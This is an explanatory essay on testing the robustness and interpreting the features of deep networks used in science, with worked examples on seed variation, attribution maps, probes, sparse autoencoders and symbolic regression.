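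Two results count against memorisation as the explanation, although AlphaFold2 may have seen many of these proteins in training. It predicted the structures poorly without decoys, whereas a network that had memorised them should have been able to reproduce them. It also ranked decoys for proteins from CASP14, a 2020 prediction contest, better than every method entered in the contest for that purpose. It is harder to exclude the possibility that the network may have learned which combinations of sequence and shape are typical of known proteins, without representing the forces that make them stable. If most new proteins resemble known ones, such a network would rank the decoys just as well. Distinguishing it from a network that does represent those forces would require changing the physics in a way that the known proteins do not cover. Researchers have since tried something similar with networks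 that predict a protein and a small bound molecule together, by altering the place where the molecule binds.

Reactions to the decoy test have been cautiously favourable. An early commentary by Didi (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy using AlphaFold*, suggested that AlphaFold might be more than a pattern recogniser. Boge accepts that, if the conclusion is correct, the network has learned something relevant to the mechanism, but he expects it to be very hard to extract and doubts that it would amount to a mechanism. An energy function would help with the first part of the folding problem, which concerns forces, but it would not explain how the chain reaches its final shape so quickly, because it ranks possible shapes without describing the path between them.

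There is also some evidence about stability. *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design*, a 2024 review, describes how the OpenFold team examined what its open reconstruction of AlphaFold2 had learned at different points in training. Separate training runs tended to go through similar stages. This makes it less likely that what AlphaFold2 learned was an accident of one run, but it does not establish that the finished networks rely on the same features, or that those features are physical. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues point out that AlphaFold has transformed structural biology whether or not it has learned new biochemical concepts. Whether it has learned them does not matter to biologists who want structures or ideas for experiments, but it does matter to those who hope to learn from the network why proteins fold as they do.

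These biologists know that AlphaFold2's training objective differs from their own aim. Boge is more worried about inadvertent misalignment, in which researchers wrongly believe that the two match. For example, physicists looking for unknown particles trained networks that turned out to respond to how complex an image was. Good results in a limited study can hide such a mistake for a long time. One precaution is to ask, before training, what besides the intended solution would lower the loss. Only accurate positions lower AlphaFold2's main loss term, so unintended solutions are unlikely, whereas many proxies can lower the usual loss for classifiers.

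## Testing whether performance is robust

A team can test performance robustness in four steps. It scores the network on held-out cases, scores it again on data from another site or instrument, changes the data in ways chosen beforehand, and retrains the network several times. The team should set its tolerance and its range of conditions before it starts, because after seeing accuracy fall by four points, it could set the tolerance at five. A network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina can illustrate these steps.

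### A held-out test set

The test set measures how accurate the network will be on new cases from the same source as the training data. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, explain what it guarantees. If the N test cases are a random sample from that source, and nobody used them to choose the network, the score is unlikely to be far from the true accuracy. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound:

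Pr(|score − accuracy| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nt²).

With 1,000 test cases, the chance that the score is wrong by five percentage points or more is less than 1.4%. This bound holds however the model works, whether it is a black box or a simple formula.

Grote and colleagues call it double dipping when a team uses the same cases to choose a network and to estimate its accuracy. This biases the estimate upward. Suppose a team trains 20 networks that all have a true accuracy of 90%, scores them on the same 1,000 test cases, and reports the best score. If the networks' errors are unrelated, the best score will be about 91.8% on average, although the chosen network is no better than the others. The bias is smaller when the networks tend to make the same mistakes, but it does not disappear. Strictly speaking, then, a team can use a test set only once.

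Leakage is a related problem, in which information about the test cases gets into training. Suppose each patient contributed ten photographs, and the team put a random 80% of the photographs in the training set. If one of a patient's photographs is in the test set, the chance that the other nine are all there too is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. The network can therefore do well by recognising patients it has already seen. The team can prevent this by putting all of a patient's photographs in the same set. In other fields, the unit to keep together might be a family of related proteins or a night of telescope observations.

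A network that has memorised its training data will score much lower on the test set than on the training set. Deep networks can memorise even pure noise. If information from the test set leaks into training, the test score will be too high and will drop when the team splits the data properly. Even without leakage, a good test score doesn't guarantee that the network will perform well on data from a different source.

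### Data from another site or instrument

The next step is to score the same network, without retraining it, on photographs from another hospital or camera. The network fails if the loss in accuracy, A(e₀) − A(e), exceeds the tolerance.

Small samples make this comparison less certain than it looks. Suppose the network scores 95% on 1,000 cases at the original hospital and 92% on 500 cases at the new one. The loss is three points with a standard error of

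√(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000 + 0.92 × 0.08 / 500) ≈ 0.014,

or 1.4 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 5.7 points. A team with a tolerance of five points can't yet say that the network passes, even though the measured loss is well inside the tolerance. It needs more cases from the new hospital.

If accuracy falls, the team still has to find out whether the cameras or the patients caused the drop. Stable accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the two sites may share a proxy, as laboratories 1 and 2 did in the example of features C and P. Testing at a site that works differently from the original is therefore more informative than testing at one that follows the same protocol.

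Some changes cannot be tested for with any existing data. Grote and colleagues note that many of the initial symptoms of COVID-19 lost their predictive value as the virus mutated. They also describe performativity, where using a model changes the thing it predicts. For example, an epidemiological forecast can influence when a government lifts a lockdown, and so alter the course of the epidemic. The only way to catch such changes is to keep checking the model's accuracy while it is in use.

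### Stress tests for named changes

A stress test measures the effect of a specific change that the team has named in advance. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish three kinds:

- A stratified test divides the existing test cases into subgroups, such as age groups, and scores each one separately.
- A shifted test scores the network on data with different characteristics, such as blurred photographs or ones from an unfamiliar camera.
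- A contrastive test changes one thing about an individual case and compares the network's outputs before and after.

Particle physicists already keep track of the ways their detectors can go wrong, so they know which changes to test. *Enhancing Photon Identification with Neural Network Methods* (2025) stress-tests networks that identify photons from the energy they leave in a calorimeter, a detector that absorbs particles and records their energy. The tests shift the energy scale, as a calibration error would, and add noise to the readings. If performance falls when only the energy scale shifts, the physicists know the cause, which they might not learn from comparing two real detectors.

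Tests that alter the inputs cover only the changes somebody has thought of. Artificial blur may also differ from the blur of a real camera, so a network could pass the test and fail in the clinic. Stratified tests use real data, but the subgroups are often small. With 40 cases and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is nearly five percentage points, so the test could easily miss a serious weakness in that subgroup.

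### Retraining and underspecification

All the tests so far apply to one trained network. Training involves random choices, including the initial weights and often the order of the examples, and a number called the random seed determines them. Retraining with different seeds produces different networks, which show how much the results depend on these choices.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trains networks to classify sequences of parentheses, using examples that fit two different rules. One rule is that a sequence is correct if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. The other also requires the parentheses to be properly nested. The rules disagree only about sequences such as ")(", which have equal numbers but the wrong order, so testing on more examples like the training data can't show which rule a network has learned. On a test set of sequences where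 the rules disagree, a network that has learned the nesting rule scores 100%, and one that has learned the counting rule scores 0%.

This is a small case of underspecification, in which several different networks are equally accurate on the available data. D'Amour and colleagues treat it as a property of the training procedure rather than of any one network, and in 2020 they looked for it in large, realistic systems. Their basic design was to train the same network repeatedly, changing only the random seed, check that the copies performed equally well on the ordinary test set, and then run stress tests on all of them. If the copies perform differently on the stress tests, the seed must be responsible, since nothing else differed.

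Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the ImageNet photographs. Their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a spread of only 0.11 points, but it varied far more on some kinds of artificially corrupted photographs.

The same thing happened in medicine when D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease and tested them on a type of camera that was missing from the training data. The networks' accuracy varied more on this camera than on the familiar ones, and a difference at least this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time (z = 2.47, p = 0.007). A hospital using the new camera could not tell from the ordinary test scores whether it had a good network or a worse one.

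Another experiment used 15 networks that predict acute kidney injury from health records. All 15 scored between 34.59 and 36.61 out of 100 on a measure that combines how many cases a network catches with how many of its alarms are correct. The researchers then altered the times in the records and the selection of laboratory tests, which depend partly on the hospital's routines as well as on how ill the patient is. Some of the networks' decisions flipped, and the affected cases mostly differed from one network to another. Two networks with nearly the same score would therefore have raised different alarms after a change in hospital routine.

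These results mean that a team should run its stress tests on every retrained copy. Even if one network passes on the new camera, next year's retrained version may fail. The differences between copies also suggest that they rely on different features, though the team cannot tell which ones from accuracy scores.

### How much scores vary between seeds

Later work has concentrated on what seed variation does to scientific claims. Medical imaging papers often report that a new method beats an old one by a point or so. Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues estimated in 2025 that 86% of classification papers making such claims had more than a 5% chance of being wrong about which method was better. Their calculation covered the chance variation in test cases but not in training. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model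 Superiority*, added the missing part. For two methods A and B, the squared standard error of the difference in their scores becomes

SE² = SE²_test + δ_A² + δ_B²,

where SE_test comes from the limited number of test cases, and δ_A and δ_B are the standard deviations of each method's score across seeds.

A larger test set reduces only SE_test. If both methods vary by one point between seeds, SE cannot fall below √2, or about 1.4 points. A one-point lead is then only 0.7 standard errors, which leaves about a 24% chance that the other method is really better, even with unlimited test cases. The lead must be at least 2.3 points to reduce that chance to 5%. With test sets of realistic size, Sanchez and colleagues found that a convincing lead must exceed three points.

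One point is a reasonable estimate of seed variation in this field. The studies that Sanchez and colleagues collected report standard deviations between 0.2 and 2.4 points. The highest was for a network that classified lymph nodes, and averaging the outputs of several such networks reduced it to 0.5. But these studies used only a few hundred cases each, and Sanchez and colleagues expect less variation on larger test sets, except perhaps within subgroups.

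A team that trains many copies of a network should report the average and spread of their performance, because keeping only the best copy is another form of double dipping. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares how the same networks score on two test sets. It measures certified robustness, which requires a mathematical proof that no small change to an input can alter the network's answer. For networks that read handwritten digits, the seeds that did well on one set also did well on the other. For networks trained on a dataset called Mars Frost, the correlation fell as low as 31.1%, so a seed's good score on one set often did not carry over to the other.

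Using one seed for everything doesn't solve the problem either. In the photon study's comparisons of training methods, all the networks started from identical weights so that differences in initial weights could not affect the comparison. But the ranking of the methods might change with different starting weights, so it is safer to repeat the comparison with several seeds.

*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a case study of prostate cancer, uses feedback from clinicians to constrain which model training produces. This makes sense when several models perform equally well on the data, because choosing between them then requires other information.

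The number of copies needed depends on how precisely a team wants to estimate the spread in scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the relative error in a standard deviation estimated from k copies is roughly 1/√(2(k − 1)). This is about 35% for five copies and 10% for 50. Five copies are enough to detect a large problem, but not to tell which of two similarly stable methods is more stable.

### Choosing a model by the spread of its losses

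One research group in particle physics defines robustness by this spread. In the conference talk *Robust by Design*, Boldyrev (2026) calls a model robust if its losses are similar across different training samples from the same population and different initial weights. "Model" here means a design with fixed settings, and each trained copy is an instance of it. In Freiesleben and Grote's scheme, the target is the loss, and the modifiers are the training sample and the initial weights.

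In *Approach to Finding a Robust Deep Learning Model*, Boldyrev, Ratnikov and Shevelev (2025) describe the calorimeter task on which they developed the method. They simulated single photons striking a calorimeter similar to one in the LHCb experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Each photon deposits energy in a grid of 15 × 15 cells, and the network estimates the photon's original energy from these 225 numbers. The loss is based on the error as a fraction of the true energy, so the same percentage error counts equally for low-energy and high-energy photons. In a separate task, the network estimates where the photon landed.

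The researchers began with 6,912 combinations of network design and training settings. They trained each once and discarded those whose loss was more than 20% above that of a simple conventional formula. They then trained a new instance of each remaining combination, with new weights and a new sample of 32,000 photons, and discarded the half with the highest average loss. They repeated this until one was left. This reduces the number of trainings because a few are enough to expose an unstable design, although many are needed to confirm a stable one. The search took 41,567 trainings, including 50 more for each of two finalists, compared with the 345,600 needed to train every candidate 50 times.

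One finalist network received only the 225 cell energies. The other also received their sum, which physicists use to estimate a photon's energy. By the researchers' criterion, the network without the sum needed at least 18,000 training examples to be robust, and the one with it needed 2,000.

The researchers also separated the two sources of variation by training 1,000 instances with only the initial weights changing, 1,000 with only the sample changing, and 1,000 with both changing. The choice of sample had slightly more effect than the initial weights without the energy sum, and slightly less with it. A team that changes only the initial weights would therefore miss a large part of the variation.

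Spread alone is a poor guide to quality. Boldyrev and colleagues point out that a model that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust by their definition. To avoid selecting such models, they choose between candidates by average loss, so their procedure mainly selects for accuracy and measures the spread of the selected models afterwards. The conventional formula, which rescales the energy sum, was more robust than the best energy network at every sample size they compared, but the network had the lower average loss with at least 24,000 training examples. A physicist who cares most about predictable errors might still prefer the formula.

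The landing-position task shows why the spread is worth plotting against the amount of data. On the simpler of two simulated datasets, the loss of the network without extra physical information fell more than threefold between 9,000 and 15,000 training examples, and its instances differed most within that range. Boldyrev and colleagues suggest that the network needs this much data to learn the centre of the energy deposits, which physicists could have given it as an input. A single instance trained on 12,000 examples would therefore be an especially unreliable basis for judging the design.

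These tests do not cover a change of detector. When the researchers moved to a more realistic dataset, with photons arriving at various angles, they retrained the selected designs from scratch. This tested whether the designs suited the new data, not whether an already trained network would still perform well on it. Boldyrev has since extended the method to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and proposes using the method to estimate the systematic uncertainty that a network adds to a measurement. Such an estimate would include the uncertainty from training but not the error from any flaw in the simulation, because that flaw would affect all the instances alike.

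### Does robustness follow from performance?

Most of this testing would be unnecessary if accurate models were always robust. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) present the best evidence that they are. They gave nine language models 100 questions from each of six benchmarks, which ranged from judging whether film reviews were favourable to answering graduate-level science questions. They asked each question in 24 ways by rewording the instructions, changing the number of worked examples, adding meaningless characters, or changing a setting that controls how random the output is. They counted a model as robust on a question if all 24 answers agreed.

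Across the models and benchmarks, performance explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness. High scores alone do not explain this result. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent across versions, it would answer all 24 versions of a question correctly in only 0.97²⁴, or 48%, of cases. On the film reviews, the models scored between 95% and 97% and were consistent on 81% to 94% of questions. Performance and robustness were also correlated, at 0.91, on a separate benchmark of questions about tables. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that robustness emerges once a model masters a task, and that researchers may need to put less effort into measuring robustness.

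This is good evidence about the changes they tested. A biologist who finds that a language model almost always sorts abstracts correctly has little reason to fear that rewording the instructions will ruin the results. But the 92.4% comes largely from comparing easy benchmarks with hard ones, since average performance ranged from 97% on the film reviews to 45% on the graduate-level questions. Choosing between models for a single task requires a different comparison. On one reading test, two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss model differed by about one point in accuracy, yet the larger was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%. D'Amour and colleagues studied this situation, where models perform equally well and performance therefore cannot predict which is more robust.

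A model can also be consistently wrong. On a set of financial questions in the table benchmark, the smallest Llama model had an accuracy of 4% and the highest robustness score of all 14 models, 0.63. The benchmark measures robustness by how much a model's score on a question changes between versions, so a model that gets every version wrong counts as perfectly robust, much like Boldyrev's constant model.

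More importantly, agreement between outputs does not show which features produced them. The 24 versions of a film review changed the instructions and formatting but kept the wording of the review. If a model judged reviews by the name of a director whose films people usually like, it could be both accurate and consistent, because the name would appear in all 24 versions. The study was not designed to test for this. It also left out changes of meaning and adversarial attacks, and its authors say that their conclusions may not extend to them. A new camera or population is a different kind of change, because it can break the link between a proxy and the label.

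Suppose the retinal network passes every step with a tolerance of five points. The team then has evidence that networks from this training procedure lose no more than five points of accuracy, allowing for sampling error. The evidence covers the hospitals and cameras the team tested, the changes it named, and retraining with new seeds and samples, so the team can rely on the networks' predictions under those conditions. It has no such evidence for untested cameras, and it does not yet know whether the networks respond to the disease or to something that accompanied the disease in every test.

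## Identifying the features a model uses

The team cannot tell from accuracy scores alone what its retinal networks respond to. Researchers have four main tools for this. Gradient saliency and Shapley values score the parts of an input by their influence on the output, probes test whether particular information can be decoded from a network's internal activations, and symbolic regression searches for a formula that approximates the network's outputs.

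### Scoring the parts of an input

An attribution method scores how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. The simplest one for deep networks uses gradients. If f(x) is the network's score for a label, the saliency of input i is

s_i = |∂f/∂x_i|,

the rate at which the score changes when x_i changes very slightly. For an image, researchers usually display these numbers as a saliency map, in which brighter pixels have larger gradients. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains, a feature can change the prediction substantially and still get a gradient near zero. This happens wherever the network's function is flat around the input.

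Shapley values avoid this problem by comparing the input with a baseline, such as a blank image or an average molecule. They come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. The calculation starts from the baseline, switches the features to their actual values one at a time, and records how much each switch changes the output. The size of each change depends on the order of the switches, so a feature's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all possible orders. Ten features can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, so the popular method SHAP approximates the values for large inputs.

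Suppose a network scores how well a molecule binds from the fit of its shape, s, and the fit of its charge, q, both between 0 and 1:

f(s, q) = min(1, 0.8s + 0.6q).

For a molecule with s = q = 1, the sum is 1.4, so the score is capped at 1. A slight change in either feature leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are zero. The Shapley values are calculated here from a baseline of s = q = 0. If shape comes first, it adds 0.8 and charge adds the remaining 0.2. If charge comes first, it adds 0.6 and shape adds 0.4. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 0.6 for shape and 0.4 for charge. A third method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input and gives slightly different values from the Shapley method.

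| Method | Shape | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline s = q = 0 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Shapley values, baseline s = q = 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Shapley values, baseline s = 1, q = 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

Attribution methods can give different scores for the same feature and all be correct, because they measure different things. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in the input, while the other methods take the difference between the model's outputs for the input and for a baseline, and divide it among the features. If the baseline molecule already has the right shape, these methods give shape a score of zero. An attribution score means little unless the researcher also reports the method and any baseline used.

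Shapley values also depend on how the calculation fills in missing features. Suppose the classifier that always follows the proxy P is applied to a case from laboratory 1 where C and P both indicate "positive". If the calculation fills in missing features at random, independently of the others, C gets a score of zero, which is right because C never affects the answer. Some versions instead fill in values that usually occur with the known features. C and P indicate the same label in 86% of laboratory 1's cases, so knowing C alone raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.86. C therefore adds 0.36 when it is included before P and 0 when it is included after P. Its score is the average, 0.18, and P's is 0.32. A researcher who used this version would wrongly conclude that the classifier uses C.

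Two other attribution methods are common in science. LIME makes many altered copies of one input and fits a simple model to the network's outputs on them. Grad-CAM uses gradients with respect to one of the network's internal layers, usually a late one, to produce a coarse map of the image regions that influenced the output.

All these methods return diagnostic features, meaning properties of the input. If the inputs are named quantities such as molecular weight, the result is easy to read. If the inputs are images, the result is only a set of locations. When a method highlights a blood vessel in a retinal photograph, a reader cannot tell whether the network used the vessel's width, its colour or a reflection from the camera.

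### Reading internal activations

A probe is a small model, often linear, that researchers train to predict a known property from a network's activations. If a probe can use the activations of a binding-prediction network to predict the charge of molecules the probe was not trained on, those activations contain information about charge. However, the network's later layers may not use that information.

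Researchers should also try the same probe on an untrained copy of the network, because random layers preserve a lot of information about the input. The same control matters in neuroscience, where *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compares networks' activations with scans of people's brains. In V1, the first area of the cortex to process vision, the untrained network matched the scans better than the conventionally trained one, by 0.031 on a correlation scale. The standard deviation across random seeds was at most 0.006, so the seed doesn't explain the difference. A good match with V1 therefore isn't evidence that training gave a network brain-like features.

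Probes find only properties that somebody has labelled. A sparse autoencoder can look for others. An autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild its input, and this kind rebuilds another network's activations x from a long list h in which nearly every entry is zero. *PairSAE* (2026) gives the usual form:

h = σ(Ex + b), x̂ = Dh + b′.

Training adjusts the tables E and D and the offsets b and b′ to bring x̂ close to x while keeping few entries of h active. Each entry of h is a parametric feature, a pattern of activation with no meaning of its own. Researchers look at which inputs activate it and try to label it.

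Much of this work in biology concerns protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences alone, for instance by predicting hidden amino acids. According to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), the InterPLM project found thousands of features in the model ESM-2 that correspond to binding sites, structural motifs and functional domains. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) expands the 320 activations of a small ESM-2 model into 10,240 features to test whether some track the local geometry of the folded protein.

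The autoencoder for ESMC, a model with six billion parameters, has 16,384 features, of which 64 are active at each amino acid. Agents based on the language model GPT-5 labelled every feature, assigning 3,096 to structural motifs, 2,984 to sites that bind other molecules and 1,189 to catalytic function. The method also works on DNA. *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models* (2025) describes features in the genome model Evo 2 that correlate with exons and introns, the coding and non-coding stretches of genes.

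These labels are best treated as hypotheses. Comparing 10,240 features with 100 known properties takes about a million tests, so if one in a thousand unrelated pairs passes by chance, there will be about 1,000 false matches. Researchers can remove most of these by repeating the tests on new proteins that are not closely related to the original ones. When a language model writes the labels, it also relies on what biologists already know, so features that correspond to something unknown are the hardest to label correctly.

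*ProtSAE* (2025) uses biological annotations while training the autoencoder, not only afterwards. This should make the features easier to interpret, but if training pushes features towards known categories, finding those categories no longer shows that the protein model had separated them by itself. A long list of labelled features also does not fully explain how a network works. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that full explanations were long the main aim of the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, but that over the past year the team has turned more to research likely to help AI safety within 18 months.

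### Finding a formula

Symbolic regression searches through formulas made of variables, constants and operations such as addition and multiplication. It typically looks for the formula g with the lowest value of

error(g) + λ × length(g),

where λ sets how much accuracy the researcher will give up for a shorter formula. Schuster and Boge cite Anders Søgaard's view that explaining a network always involves a compromise of this kind. A complete description would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could take it in.

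The search can aim to reproduce either the network's outputs or the value of a unit in a hidden layer. Hidden units are harder because a unit may encode a physical quantity on an unfamiliar scale. Suppose a unit computes u = k(½mv²), where m is a mass, v is a speed, and k is some unknown increasing function. No simple formula may fit u itself. But whatever k is, the chain rule gives

∂u/∂m : ∂u/∂v = ½v² : mv = v : 2m,

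so the search can look for a formula whose gradient points in the same direction. Sebastian Wetzel developed a method on this principle in 2025. It can identify the combination of mass and speed but not the scale, since log m + 2 log v has the same gradient direction as ½mv².

Symbolic regression returns a relation between diagnostic features, which is closer to what a physicist wants than a map of pixels. Schuster and Boge warn that a formula can be true of the physical system without describing how the network works. Some methods use a network only to compress the data before searching for a formula. The formula may also hold only within the range of the data. For a pendulum that swings by less than 10 degrees, the angle and its sine differ by about 0.5% at most, so a search that favours short formulas will probably return the angle instead of the correct sine.

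None of the four tools can establish that a feature belongs to the phenomenon. Lamarr Institute's *AI in the Natural Sciences* summarises a 2025 article in which the chemist Jürgen Bajorath separates three tasks: finding the features a model uses, judging what they mean scientifically, and testing by experiment whether they cause the effect. Attribution, probes and symbolic regression help with the first task.

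### Two criteria for a trustworthy explanation

It is hard to check whether the features a large network uses have been identified correctly, because nobody has a list of them. Schuster and Boge call this the ground-truth problem. They respond by testing explanations for consistency, using two criteria.

Write z for a case, meaning an input together with the network's output, and X(z) for the explanation that a method gives of it. Let X̂ be a second method, and let c convert its explanations into the form that the first one uses. For instance, a technique called Shap-CAM turns Shapley values into heat maps. Finally, d measures the distance between explanations and d′ the distance between cases. An explanation has *explanatory robustness* if different methods agree on the same case and do not agree on cases that differ:

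d(X(z), c(X̂(z))) < ε,

d′(z₁, z₂) > γ ⇒ d(X(z₁), c(X̂(z₂))) > ε′.

A single method has *explanation method robustness* if it treats similar cases alike and different cases differently:

d′(z₁, z₂) < α ⇒ d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) < δ,

d′(z₁, z₂) > α′ ⇒ d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) > δ′.

The researcher sets the tolerances to suit the context. Both criteria also apply to whole networks, with f₁ and f₂ in place of z₁ and z₂. Schuster and Boge require each method to satisfy method robustness before being compared with others, since unreliable methods can agree by chance. The methods must also have the same goal, which rules out comparing a SHAP analysis of a network's overall behaviour with a LIME explanation of one prediction.

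The conditions about different cases are meant to exclude methods whose explanations don't depend on the network. A method that highlighted the centre of every photograph would give similar cases similar explanations, and it would agree perfectly with another method that did the same. Schuster and Boge relax these conditions because two quite different moles may be cancerous for the same reason. Different cases may then receive similar explanations, but only with a probability below some limit.

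Popular methods have failed every part of this test. Some of the studies that Schuster and Boge cite found that SHAP and LIME rarely agree. In another, researchers added a constant to every input of a network, and several kinds of saliency map changed even though the network's predictions did not. A comparison of many methods found none that always gave similar explanations for similar cases, although gradient-based methods did better than those that use only a network's outputs. Cynthia Rudin gives an example of the opposite fault, where two very different predictions have nearly the same saliency map.

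*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) reports the best-known failure. Julius Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from trained networks with maps from networks whose weights they had randomized. They also trained networks on randomly assigned labels. If a map shows what a network has learned, it should change greatly in both tests. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the weights were randomized, but some other maps barely did. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on their way back through the network, produced maps much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without any training. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows the same problem in another method, whose map still contained the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had random weights.

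How far this discredits a method is disputed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the comparison does not separate the network's effect on the map from other influences. For example, if an object's outline is what matters in a photograph, even an edge detector will mark the right pixels. On tasks designed to remove such influences, guided backpropagation did as well as plain gradients. It is sensible to run the randomization test on one's own network and data. A map that stays the same after randomization provides no evidence of what that network learned, even if the same method is useful elsewhere.

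Schuster and Boge acknowledge that an explanation could meet both criteria and still be wrong. They add that existing studies show only that failing the criteria undermines trust in an explanation, and that researchers still need to measure how often consistent explanations are right, using networks for which the correct explanation is known.

The criteria can also mislead when researchers apply them to whole networks. Schuster and Boge suggest measuring the difference between two networks mainly by their outputs. But when shape and charge are closely correlated, a network that uses shape and one that uses charge can have nearly the same outputs. Under the criterion, their explanations should then be similar, so a method that correctly identified the two features would fail. When explanations differ between networks that perform equally well, researchers therefore have to ask whether the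 method is erratic or the networks use different features.

### Attribution maps and random seeds

*Reliability of Neural Networks as Diagnostic Tools for Information Extraction* (Wörl, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Mainz, measures how much attribution maps vary between networks that differ only in their random choices during training. These experiments first appeared in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, 2023).

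In the main one, they trained 30 copies of ResNet18, a standard image network, to sort photographs into ten classes. The copies' accuracy ranged only from 87.4% to 89.1%. For each photograph, they computed the average map μ over the copies and the standard deviation σ at each pixel. The signal-to-noise ratio is

SNR = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. For plain gradients, the ratio averaged 0.59, so the noise was about 70% larger than the signal. The differences were not just fine speckle. In a photograph of a golf ball, the areas that single networks' maps highlighted had almost no overlap with those in the average map.

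Averaging over n networks divides the noise by the square root of n. The last column of the table gives the number of ResNet18 networks one would have to average to reach a ratio of 3, calculated from this rule.

| Method | SNR of a single network's map | Networks needed for SNR of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.39 | about 60 |
| Plain gradients | 0.59 | about 26 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | about 19 |
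| LIME | 1.00 | about 9 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 1.17 | about 7 |
| Grad-CAM, last layers | 2.36 | 2 |

Maps of pure noise would score about 0.18 in this experiment, because the average of 30 random maps is not exactly zero. SHAP's score is only about twice that. Wörl does not conclude that SHAP is a bad method. SHAP may track the features of each network more precisely than the other methods do. If so, it will show the differences between networks more clearly. Grad-CAM's maps are more stable partly because they are coarse.

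Random initial weights cause only part of the noise. Most of it remained when all the copies started from the same weights, which raised the ratio from 0.69 to 0.83. In smaller experiments with photographs of clothing, maps were noisier in deeper networks and cleaner in wider ones. The cleanest maps came from very simple networks without nonlinear layers. Training such a network has a single best solution, which every run approaches, whereas training a deep network can reach many different solutions.

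Wörl's remedy is to average the maps of many independently trained networks. This suits a scientist who wants to learn about the data rather than about any single network, but it is less suitable for checking the one network a hospital is about to install. If 15 networks rely on shape and 15 on charge, the average map gives each feature half the credit, which describes none of the 30 networks. A researcher should therefore also look at the spread of the individual maps and check whether they fall into distinct groups.

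Averaging within one network takes less computation. SmoothGrad does this by adding random noise to the input many times and averaging the resulting gradients. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) compares networks trained on separate sets of 500,000 photographs and finds that smoothing makes their saliency maps more alike. But the average is in effect the gradient of a blurred version of the network's function, so some of the stability comes from representing the actual network less faithfully.

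A less detailed approach is to identify only which regions of an image a model uses. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into regions and compares how different networks rank them. The correlations between these rankings stayed stable across seeds, although individual maps can vary. Knowing the region may be enough to detect a proxy such as an ink mark beside a mole.

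Wörl also applied attribution to a scientific problem, the prediction of cloud patterns. The network received seven atmospheric quantities, including temperature, humidity and wind, at 49 heights, and had to reproduce satellite images of clouds. She held back all the 2014 data for validation. The network's predictions scored about 1.4 times as high on a correlation measure as an estimate calculated from the physical model's own cloud water and ice.

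The maps for the most relevant variables were much more stable here than in the photograph experiments. They emphasised humidity at medium heights and surface temperature, in line with established physics. When the network predicted clouds some hours ahead, the important areas shifted with the wind. These results are encouraging for scientific uses, but they come from one application, and predicting a whole image may constrain a network more than predicting a single label.

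Removing several of the physical quantities and retraining often made little difference to the predictions, so much of the information about clouds is present in more than one variable. This makes it harder to name the decisive variables, because a map can show which variable a network used without showing that the network needed it. Wörl therefore treats the maps as evidence of structure in the data, not of causes.

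### When several features fit equally well

Redundant variables are one source of a wider problem that Yao and Hagar (2023), in *Who Makes the Choice?*, call non-uniqueness. They contrast scientists who use only a network's outputs with those who want to adopt the features it has captured. The second group must choose among many candidates for each of the three senses of "feature".

A chemist has to make several choices to interpret the binding network. Many different sets of weights give the same predictions, so there are many parametric features to examine. One pattern of activation might correspond to a molecule's weight, its number of atoms or its surface area, which are closely correlated. If the chemist settles on surface area, it could matter because a larger surface touches more of the protein or because it displaces more water. The network does not determine these choices, so the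 chemist relies on background knowledge to make them, and the resulting "discovery" is partly the chemist's own contribution.

This problem is not fatal, since scientists also have to interpret the readings of ordinary instruments. It matters most where scientists have little background knowledge, which is also where people most hope to learn from networks.

Sara Pernille Jensen makes a related argument in UDNN's *Machine Learning meets Scientific Understanding*, the programme of a 2025 workshop in Dortmund. She argues that when a network's information about a physical quantity is spread over many units, the data will often not determine which quantity the network represents. Her examples include kinetic energy K, potential energy U, total energy E = K + U, and the Lagrangian L = K − U, a quantity from which physicists derive equations of motion. If a layer contains information about any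 two of these, it contains information about all four.

A small calculation shows why looking at the next layer may not help. Suppose that layer computes 3K + U. Then

3K + U = E + 2K = 2E + L.

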